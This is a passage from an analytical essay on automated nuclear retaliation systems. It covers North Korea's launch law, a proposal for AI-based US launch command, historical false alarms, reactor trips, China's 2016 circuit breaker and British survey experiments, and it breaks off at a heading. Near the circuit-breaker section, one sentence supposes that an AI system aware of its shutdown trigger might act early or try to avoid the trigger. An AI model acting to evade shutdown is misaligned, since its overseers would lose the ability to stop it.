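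A law can require a strike "automatically" and still rely on people to carry it out, so the word does not show that North Korea has a machine to launch one. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise the strike if Kim was killed. On that reading, the clause predelegates launch authority, and "automatically" means without a further order from Kim. The Furtherance orders before 1968 were automatic in much the same sense.

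The difference matters for deterrence because a North Korean general, unlike a machine, cares what happens after the strike. Once Kim is dead, the general no longer has to fear punishment by him and might prefer to surrender, bargain or run. In deciding whether to retaliate, he has the same reasons as any other survivor to do nothing. Kim can reduce this problem by choosing zealous officers, but he cannot remove it by passing a law.

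A human subordinate also has to decide what "in danger" means. In a conventional war, American and South Korean forces might bomb radars or communications centres to protect their aircraft. An officer who lost contact with Pyongyang could take this for the start of an attack on Kim and conclude that the law required him to launch. Analysts quoted in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* warned that giving lower commanders launch authority during a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely. The officer might also hold back because the situation looked ambiguous, whereas a machine with the same instruction could do so only if its programmers had anticipated the ambiguity.

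In September 2023 North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution. That made the policy look more permanent but did not identify who would act for Kim.

### The American debate about a dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists proposed a more automated system. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to decide. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy cruise missile might arrive undetected.

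They saw serious drawbacks in three other responses the United States could make: building forces better able to survive a first strike, striking first when it learned that an attack was coming, or stationing its own fast missiles near its rivals to push them into arms control. Their fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide ahead of time how to answer various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that AI was "no panacea" and said they mainly wanted the problem of shrinking time to be taken seriously.

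The proposal attracted attention partly because of its title. In *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) summarised it as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* and described the human role in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of a warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the closest of these scenarios and authorise the chosen response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, as Belyakov had wanted Soviet leaders to do.

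This system would respond when it detected incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. A false warning could therefore start a war before anything had landed. Lowther and McGiffin need the early response because their argument is about time, while a system designed only to survive decapitation could wait for the explosions.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied first that the time problem was exaggerated. Russia's Avangard glider is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more time but less certainty about where it would land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could hit a port but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines were a real danger, but had been for decades. He did not directly answer the claim about a six-minute hypersonic cruise missile,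 then still in development.

O'Brien also doubted that a computer could understand a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, while conceding that nobody can practise nuclear war as a program practises Go. O'Brien added that a Go player can always see where the pieces are. In a crisis, an adversary would feed false information to American sensors, and fighting might destroy the satellites and communications links that carry the real information. People would struggle with this too, but he saw no sign that a machine would do better. He would use AI only to sort intelligence for human decision-makers.

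To make warnings more reliable, Lowther and McGiffin's later article proposes that several differently designed algorithms assess the same data, and that the system pass on a warning only if they all agree. If three algorithms each mistook one harmless event in 100 for an attack, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about once in a million events. But algorithms that learn from the same records and use the same satellites will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real rate could be far higher. The rule also makes retaliation less certain. If each algorithm recognised 95 percent of real attacks, again with independent errors, all three would agree on only about 86 percent of them. Lowther and McGiffin would have a human resolve any disagreement, but this would fail if the attack had already killed the people responsible for doing so.

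O'Brien's other main argument was that the United States always has missile submarines at sea. An attacker who destroyed every silo and bomber would still face retaliation from them, so the president does not have to decide in six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, had argued two years earlier that an immediate launch decision is needed only in exceptional cases. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted the United States to give up launching on warning altogether and focus on a command system that could survive an attack and keep working.

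The surviving submarines still need an order, and here Lowther and McGiffin have a better case than O'Brien allowed. He suggested more mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight, or simply sending American submarines out with a letter of last resort. The letter would be harder to adopt than that suggests. American submarine crews could once launch without codes from outside, but by 1997 the Pentagon had fitted every submarine missile with a lock that prevents this. For a captain to act on the letter, the United States would have to put the codes on board or remove the locks, which would bring back the risk of unauthorised launch that the locks were meant to eliminate. Aircraft and radio links avoid that problem, but they work only if somebody with the authority to give the order is still alive.

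### Promises to keep humans in control

American policy has moved away from automatic launch. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint pledge that year. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence act to declare it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

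These commitments are hard to verify. The statement by Biden and Xi is not a treaty and provides for no inspections, and Russia was not a party to it or to the 2022 pledge. A foreign government would have the same difficulty as Danwatch in telling from outside whether a person or a circuit completes a launch order. None of the commitments rules out predelegation, since an officer given launch authority in advance is human. Podvig's operator, who turns a key whenever a red light comes on, would arguably satisfy them too.

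Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode is harder to reconcile with the American law, which refers to human action in carrying out the president's decision. In automatic mode, nobody acts between the warning and the launch order. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that the president keeps control by choosing the responses and switching the system on. Congress would still probably have to change its stated policy before the United States could adopt the mode, though a declaration of policy is a weaker barrier than a ban.

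| Remedy | Who decides | What must survive | How the adversary knows | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US command aircraft | The president or a successor | That person, an aircraft and a link to the forces | The aircraft and tests are public | The successor cannot reach a command post |
| US predelegation | A senior commander | The commander and a link to the forces | Officially it did not, because presidents kept it secret | A commander mistakes an accident for war |
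| British letter | The prime minister in advance, or the captain | One submarine, its crew and the letter | The practice is public, the contents secret | The captain misreads silence, or the enemy sinks the submarine |
| North Korean law | Probably a designated official | That official, some missiles and a link to them | The law is public | The official misjudges a conventional attack, or refuses to act |
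| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | The president in advance, with software choosing the closest response | Sensors, computers and links to the forces | The president announces the switch | A false warning starts a launch |

Britain's example is the best evidence that a state can leave the decision to people and still threaten to retaliate after losing its government. But Britain can wait because its submarines are hard to find and it trusts their captains with weapons they could fire on their own. North Korea lacks at least the first advantage. In 2019, its only missile submarine was a small diesel boat that, according to Lewis and Tertrais, could not stay submerged for more than a few days. A government with few hidden weapons and little trust in its generals has the most to gain from automating retaliation, but it would probably also have the weakest sensors for the system.

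## False alarms and accidental triggering in automatic systems

Even good sensors can produce false alarms. American and Soviet warning equipment was among the most expensive ever built, yet it repeatedly signaled nuclear attacks that were not happening.

Software that launches on warning, as in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, could turn a false alarm directly into a war. Perimeter also requires authorisation from the leaders, a loss of contact with them and nuclear explosions on national territory. Checking the known false alarms against these conditions shows which conditions would have prevented a launch, although Perimeter was on duty only for the latest alarm, in 1995.

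### American alarms in 1979 and 1980

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at the NORAD air defence command showed a massive Soviet strike on American command posts and nuclear forces. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, senior officers immediately held a threat assessment conference, and the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, and an airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that six minutes later, leaders decided against retaliating because satellite data showed no missiles.

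Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The false attack was convincing because the software's programmers had meant it to be. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it also appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the other three centres relied on NORAD for their overall picture of an attack, so the matching displays were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The satellites provided a separate check.

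One famous story about these alarms is hard to date. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The archive places this in the middle of the night on 9 November 1979, which is hard to reconcile with that day's alarm, since it began shortly before 9 a.m. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on Podvig's website, links the story to an alarm on 3 June 1980, which came at night.

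That article reconstructs the 1980 alarms from declassified documents and a report to the Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater. At the time, duty officers held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches, and judged fewer than 100 of the events potential threats to North America. NORAD estimated that computer and communications faults produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these cases before June 1980.

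On 28 May 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and another at the Pentagon's alternate command centre briefly showed 9,000. Officers apparently dismissed both as random faults.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board and start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, the display cleared, and the crews shut their engines down. Then the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's own display showed 200 missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference and, although staff at every command post reportedly believed the data were wrong, later raised it to a more senior level. That prompted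 an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 missiles that "had already impacted". The officers looking at it had reason to doubt the display because they were still alive. A program would have lacked that check if it took its evidence of explosions from the warning computers instead of from separate detectors.

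The alarm returned on the afternoon of 6 June, after NORAD had restored its computers' earlier configuration to try to reproduce the error. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, some bomber crews started their engines again, but the alarm did not lead to another senior-level conference. Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the officers' conference had ended, even though NORAD knew its system was producing errors.

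Engineers blamed a computer chip that cost 47 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. The chip randomly put a 2 where there should have been a zero, so the message used to check the system produced false warnings. This fault does not explain the reading of 9,000 or the reading of six missiles on 6 June.

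Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might sometimes mislead. According to Time, he added that there was no chance that anyone would take irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. His assurance depended on having people between the computers and the missiles, so it would not apply to a system that launched automatically on warning.

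*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* criticizes how officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon handled the two June alarms. The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but they still gave great weight to a display full of random numbers because their checklists told them how to respond to it. They could have ended both alarms much sooner, though nobody came close to ordering a launch.

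None of these alarms would have met Perimeter's conditions. No bomb had exploded, Washington could still reach its forces, and the officers never held the highest-level conference, which would have included the president.

### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is better known, largely because of the officer who dismissed it. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow that night. Shortly after midnight, the satellite system's computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed within minutes by several more. The computer automatically passed the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no faults, but the visual images did not confirm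 a launch, and he reported that the alarm was false.

Podvig lists three further reasons that Petrov gave for his judgement:

- A surprise attack was unlikely, even at such a tense time.
- A real American attack would not consist of a handful of missiles.
- The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier and was known for false alarms.

These reasons came from what he knew about the United States and his own equipment, and he could not have found them by inspecting the sensors. Invented figures can illustrate why they mattered. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack was one in a million, and that the satellites raised a false alarm one night in a thousand. Even if they never missed a real attack, an alarm would mean only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that missiles were coming. But if a crisis had raised the chance of attack that night to one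 in a thousand, the same alarm would mean roughly even odds. Leaders would also be most likely to activate a dead hand during a crisis.

A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Podvig thinks the danger was somewhat exaggerated. Commanders would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, and there is no evidence that the General Staff was considering a response. If the leaders had believed the alarm, their most serious immediate step would have been to issue the preliminary command, which Chatham House also identifies as the possible consequence. If Perimeter had been on duty, the leaders might have authorised it, but there would have been no explosions and no loss of contact.

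On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the same site, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a path towards the North Pole. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar's operators.

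Accounts of the next few minutes conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says that the alert activated the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. It adds that the three men conferred while following the rocket on their terminals, and that strategic forces received a signal to increase their readiness. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase. Podvig doubts this account. No disinterested source with good knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

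In either account, the leaders were alive and in contact with their forces, and no nuclear weapon had exploded, so Perimeter could not have met its conditions that morning unless its own detectors had also failed. Even in the more alarming account, the leaders could have issued only the preliminary command at that stage, and Podvig finds no report that they did.

Less famous errors had simpler causes. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East was showing his system to a visiting party official. He ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and a simulated missile attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system identified a calibration trajectory as a real American missile. NORAD's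 alarm that November was the third time in less than two years that test or training data had been mistaken for an attack.

### An order that went out by mistake

In the mid-1970s, the Soviet missile forces received a mistaken order, which only one missile division obeyed. The error came from the command system, not the sensors. Podvig reports that a technical malfunction automatically generated the order and sent it to about thirty command centres.

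He also notes that the order was not a preliminary command in the usual sense. Yarynich, whose book describes the incident, used the term differently. The order raised the alert level, as leaders might do in a crisis, but did not connect the launch system or authorise a reserve command post to retaliate. Even if it had been a genuine preliminary command, there would have been no explosion or loss of contact for Perimeter to detect.

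If the thirty command centres had been automatic, they would all have obeyed the false order. The operators' scepticism prevented that, but it would have left almost the whole force unprepared if the order had been real. Podvig thinks that frequent malfunctions helped to keep operators sceptical. If so, more reliable equipment could make them more likely to believe the few errors that remain.

The table applies Perimeter's conditions to all the main cases, as far as published accounts allow.

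| Event | Authorisation from the leaders | Contact with the leaders lost | Nuclear explosion on home territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alert order, mid-1970s | No | No | No |
| NORAD alarm, November 1979 | No | No | No |
| NORAD alarms, June 1980 | No | No | No, though a display showed impacts |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Possible, if the leaders had believed it | No | No |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Possible, but no report that they gave it | No | No |

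Requiring explosions is a strong safeguard because a fault in a satellite, radar or chip cannot meet that condition alone. The recorded errors are a much greater problem for a system that launches on warning, since it does not wait for explosions. But these errors began in warning and command equipment, so they don't show how often Perimeter's explosion detectors gave false readings.

### Safeguards that fail together

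Requiring two signals greatly reduces the risk of accidental triggering if the signals fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that during one activation the equipment has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly reporting a loss of contact, and the detectors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an explosion at the same time. If the two failures are independent, both will happen together in 1 activation out of 100,000 on average.

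The first figure may be too optimistic, because the US Pacific Command often lost contact with Washington. If contact were down a tenth of the time, the chance of a coincidence at any given moment would be 1 in 10,000.

The assumption that the two signals are independent matters more. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of losing contact by the chance of an explosion reading given that contact has been lost. In a conventional war, bombs could both cut the cables and shake the ground near the seismic detectors. If one in ten losses of contact came with a false explosion reading, both signals would occur together in 1 out of 1,000 activations, 100 times as often as multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats safeguards that look separate, as NORAD's faulty chip did on a small scale.

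The worst case is a single nuclear explosion that destroys the capital and so produces both signals. If the cause were an accident or a terrorist bomb, the equipment would detect both conditions correctly, but the trigger would still be false because no state had attacked. More detectors would only confirm the explosion. If such a detonation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring during an activation, it would be ten times as likely as the independent failures in the first example.

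Evidence of incoming missiles would help rule out a terrorist bomb. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Soviet supreme commander could normally issue a launch order only after the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal, which required radar confirmation. But the chapter does not list that signal among the conditions for launching without him. If he had already authorised retaliation during a crisis, a terrorist bomb in Moscow might therefore have met every listed condition.

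Designers could require the system to detect explosions in several distant places before it retaliates. This would exclude most accidents, but an attacker might then destroy the capital with one warhead without triggering retaliation. An officer could weigh other evidence, such as whether any radar had tracked a missile or whether a terrorist group had made threats.

Somebody might also create the signals on purpose. Hart and Goldwater worried in 1980 that an adversary could feed "stray and erroneous data" into the American warning system to confuse its operators. A dead hand would give a third country that wanted two rivals to destroy each other an even stronger incentive to create such signals.

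### When automation reduces the risk of war

A government might accept some risk of a false launch if the system prevented enough real attacks. Let *a* be the chance that leaders activate the system in a given year, *f* the chance of a false launch during an activation, and *d* the amount by which automation reduces the yearly chance of attack. Automation reduces the overall risk of war only if:

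*a* × *f* < *d*

Suppose that leaders have a 5 percent chance of activating the system in a given year, and that automation removes 0.1 percentage points of yearly attack risk. The chance of a false launch per activation must then stay below 0.001 / 0.05, or 2 percent. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has reliable estimates of them. The result is quite sensitive to the choice:

| Yearly chance of activation | Yearly attack risk removed | False launch per activation must stay below |
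|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 percentage points | 2% |
| 50% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.2% |
| Always on | 0.1 percentage points | 0.1% per year |
| 5% | 0.001 percentage points | 0.02% |

A limit of 2 percent looks easy to meet. Even the common-cause example, with one false trigger per 1,000 activations, is well below it. A defender of a dead hand could fairly argue that a low risk during rare activations may be better than leaving the country open to decapitation.

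The last row is the main difficulty with that defence, because *d* may be that small where submarines or officers in a bunker already deter an attacker. A false launch in 1 of every 1,000 activations would then be five times the permitted rate. Similarly, *f* should count only the false launches that an officer would have stopped.

The formula also assumes that switching the system on does not make an attack more likely. In the first row, if the announcement made a frightened adversary 2 percentage points more likely to strike during that crisis, the whole benefit would disappear even if the machine never misfired. Activation would also probably come during a conventional war or severe tension, so peacetime tests could underestimate *f*.

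Experience could not settle the matter in time either. To be 95 percent confident that the false-launch rate was below 2 percent, engineers would need about 150 realistic activations without a false launch. At one activation every 20 years, that would take 3,000 years. Engineers can test the parts far more often, but testing them separately is a poor way to find common causes that make several fail together. Automatic shutdown systems in industry and finance have a much longer operating record, because their errors are usually survivable.

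### What reactor trips show about unneeded stops

A nuclear reactor has an automatic shutdown, called a trip or scram, which drives control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts unplanned scrams, automatic and manual, for every 7,000 hours that a reactor runs, and it gives a plant extra scrutiny if the count exceeds three. American reactors each had several a year in the early 1980s and now average fewer than one. Engineers still have dozens of cases a year to learn from across the fleet.

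Many unplanned scrams follow a real fault, such as a turbine failure, that would not have damaged the core. These are not false triggers, but the operator still loses revenue while the reactor is shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that is out of service for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $960,000 at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

A dead-hand system could use a method that lets reactor designers reduce false shutdowns without making real ones less reliable. A common arrangement uses four sensor channels and shuts the reactor down if any two detect danger. Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real emergency, and the errors are independent. The probability of a false shutdown is then about 0.06 percent. The probability of missing a real emergency, which requires at least three channels to fail,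 is about 0.0004 percent. Both are far below the 1 percent error rate of a single channel.

Redundant safeguards can also fail together from a common cause. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system correctly signaled a shutdown, but both of the redundant circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stuck, largely because of poor maintenance. The operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The same failure had gone unnoticed three days earlier because an operator had shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

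Even a successful reactor shutdown carries some risk, because the fuel continues to produce heat and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors stopped automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted. An unnecessary shutdown, or trip, also stresses the plant, which is one reason regulators count trips as well as checking that the trip system works.

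The cost of repeated unneeded stops creates pressure to weaken a safeguard. Suppose these stops cost an operator $10 million a year, while the trip system prevents a $10 billion accident that would otherwise have a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. The system saves $20 million a year on average, twice what the stops cost, but a manager could see those losses for a whole career without ever seeing the system prevent an accident. Before the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, operators blocked a trip that would have stopped the reactor when the turbines shut down, so that they could repeat a test if the first attempt failed. Investigators have disagreed about whether blocking the trip affected the outcome, but other operators could easily have the same reason to block one.

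### Why China abandoned its circuit breaker

China's stock-market circuit breaker began operating on 4 January 2016 and lasted four trading days. It followed two published rules. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5 percent in a day, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7 percent, the exchanges would close until the next day. The pause was meant to give investors time to calm down.

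On the first day the index fell by 5 percent and trading stopped. When it resumed, the index reached the 7 percent limit within minutes and the exchanges closed. On 7 January the same sequence closed the exchanges within the first half hour, after only about 15 minutes of trading. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the mechanism.

The commission's spokesman, Deng Ge, blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rushed to sell before the index reached the limit, fearing they would be unable to sell afterwards, and so pushed it towards the limit. The rules made this worse because trading paused briefly after a 5 percent fall and stopped for the day if the fall grew by only two more percentage points. Once trading resumed after the pause, anyone who waited risked missing the last chance to sell that day.

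The circuit breaker did not cause the whole fall. Investors were already worried about a weaker currency, poor economic news and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large investors. The market also fell considerably further later in January, when the circuit breaker was no longer in use. Its design probably mattered more than the principle of halting trading automatically. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 percent and again after 13 percent, and close only after 20 percent. They halted trading four times in March 2020, never twice on the same day.

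Similarly, if a government announces that it will switch to automatic retaliation once a crisis reaches a certain stage, an opponent who already expects war has a reason to strike before that stage. Both Belyakov's plan and Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode carry this risk. An AI system that knew what would trigger its shutdown might also act early, though unlike a panicking investor, it might try to avoid the trigger altogether.

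The Chinese regulator could correct its mistake overnight because it had seen the mechanism operate twice and the exchanges could reopen the next morning. A dead hand that has never fired creates no such pressure to remove it, even if its designers have badly misjudged the risk. Its owners may take the absence of a launch as proof that it is safe, but a system with a 2 percent chance of a false launch per activation would have about an 82 percent chance of getting through its first ten activations without one.

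## Survey experiments and war games on automated nuclear threats

Whether a dead hand is worth the risk of misfiring depends partly on how much more credible an opponent finds it than a human threat. No government is known to have announced during a crisis that it had put a computer in control of its nuclear weapons, so researchers have no historical case to study. Instead, they have described such threats to politicians and the public in survey experiments, and observed experts in war games where machines do some of the fighting.

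Schwartz and Horowitz carried out the most direct test, in three experiments in Britain. They preregistered their predictions, recording them before collecting any data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Their 2025 preprint, *Out of the Loop*, compares ambiguous, explicit and automated threats. *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the journal version, concentrates on whether automation adds anything to an explicit threat.

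### A Russian threat over Estonia

In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty obligation to help defend. Every respondent first read that Putin had publicly warned NATO not to launch missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or use strike aircraft against them. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but respondents also read a reminder that Russia had a large stockpile of them.

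Respondents then read one of two versions of a threat by Putin to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make the final decision, and Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon as soon as its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated one, the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz had Putin threaten to use "at least one" weapon because people might not believe a threat of all-out attack, given NATO's ability to retaliate.

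The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British citizens, about half of whom read each explicit version. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. This made the two versions more alike and any difference harder to detect. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament using the second study's wording. Because the group was small, each MP read both explicit versions, in random order.

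To measure credibility, the researchers asked respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. To measure effectiveness, they asked respondents how strongly they would support crossing it, on a seven-point scale. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

### Explicit and ambiguous threats

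An explicit nuclear threat affected both the public and the MPs more than the ambiguous warning did. In the first study, the share of respondents who thought Russia more likely than not to use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 percent, while support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The public also became less willing to give Estonia military help that Putin had not forbidden. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the explicit threat to have more effect because a leader who makes a specific public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, which gives others a reason to believe the threat.

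Explicit threats also worked against Russia. Compared with the ambiguous warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, and made people more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Both automated and human-controlled threats had these effects, and automation made no significant difference to any of the three attitudes. This may be because people already thought Russia very dangerous once Putin had threatened to fire a nuclear weapon at Britain, which left little room for automation to change their views.

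Everyone read the ambiguous version first, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. Respondents might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, although earlier research that Schwartz and Horowitz cite found little evidence of this. The public studies compare automated and human-controlled threats more cleanly because each person read only one explicit version, chosen at random.

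### What automation added

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

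Automation made the threat more credible to the public in both studies, but the evidence that it made people back down is weaker. In 2023, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the human-controlled version. In 2024, the difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to distinguish from chance. This may be because the 2024 wording was milder and left room for an override, but two surveys five months apart can't prove it.

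The MPs' answers are more puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz give these averages, with higher numbers in the second row meaning more opposition to crossing the line:

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, human-controlled | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
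| Chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out its explicit threat whether or not it was automated, but automation reduced their support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points, or roughly ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The automated system was unfamiliar and nobody can bargain with a computer, so MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for it and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have felt that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for abandoning Estonia. Either explanation could also apply to the public. In the 2023 study, perceived credibility accounted for over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line, so much of the effect had other causes.

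A third possibility is that the difference arose by chance. On the full seven-point scale, automation moved MPs' average response by only 0.18 of a point. The p-value was about 0.04, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 4 percent of the time if automation had no effect. According to the preprint, the tests checked whether differences were greater than zero. If they were one-sided, the more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, which most researchers would not call significant.

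The average MP leaned towards intervening even when facing the automated threat. Weeks after the survey, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz think their results contradict him, because explicit threats shifted MPs' answers. But the shift was small, and an average answer of 3.0 fits his statement fairly well.

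In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes "meaningful but modest". They put the effect on credibility among the public at over 13 points rather than 12.3. The higher figure probably comes from the 2024 study, since they also mention a sample of more than 1,000.

### Whether complying looks any safer

An automatic threat gives an adversary a reason to comply only if complying makes the adversary safer. In the 2023 study, automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by more than 13 points if it did not. Among the MPs, staying on the right side of the line reduced the average perceived risk by 12.2 points under the human-controlled threat and by 10.9 points under the automated one. If these figures are taken at face value, someone who cared only about avoiding nuclear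 use would have no stronger reason to give in to the automated threat than to one controlled by Putin himself.

Some respondents evidently reasoned differently. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of an accident might push a country to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and lead Putin to switch the system off, but much less sense if he would leave it on for as long as Russian troops were in Estonia.

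MPs expected hardly any more accidents from the automated system, perhaps because they assumed that Russia would test it thoroughly before using it. Specialists seem less confident. Onderco and Zutt (2021) surveyed 85 experts from around the world, and a large majority thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The history of false alarms also supports the public's view over the MPs', because the system in the scenario launches on warning, without waiting for an explosion.

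### An invasion instead of a decapitation strike

Unlike a dead hand, the hypothetical Russian system in the experiments would respond to a conventional attack on Russian troops abroad while Putin was alive and in contact with his forces. The experiments therefore concern his willingness to start a nuclear war over Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz leave to future research whether automation would help deter a decapitation strike.

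Because threats that go beyond self-defence are harder to believe, the experiments might understate how much automation could strengthen a purely defensive threat. They might also overstate it, since a defensive threat is already easier to believe and automation could add less. Schwartz and Horowitz consider their scenario a fair test. Britain's treaty obligation, its own nuclear weapons and Putin's record of unfulfilled threats make respondents harder to frighten, but Russia's willingness to accept huge losses in Ukraine and its history with Perimeter make the threat more plausible.

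Respondents also learn from the scenario that the system is real and running, which removes the most difficult practical problem. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government could hardly prove this to an enemy without showing it the source code. They think the claim might be more believable from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his generals.

The automated version of the text also contained more alarming detail than the human-controlled one. In it, Putin had made a further public announcement, the system used AI, and intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was switched on. Any of these details might have made respondents take the threat more seriously, whether or not they cared if a human or a machine made the final decision.

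### Automation as a signal in war games

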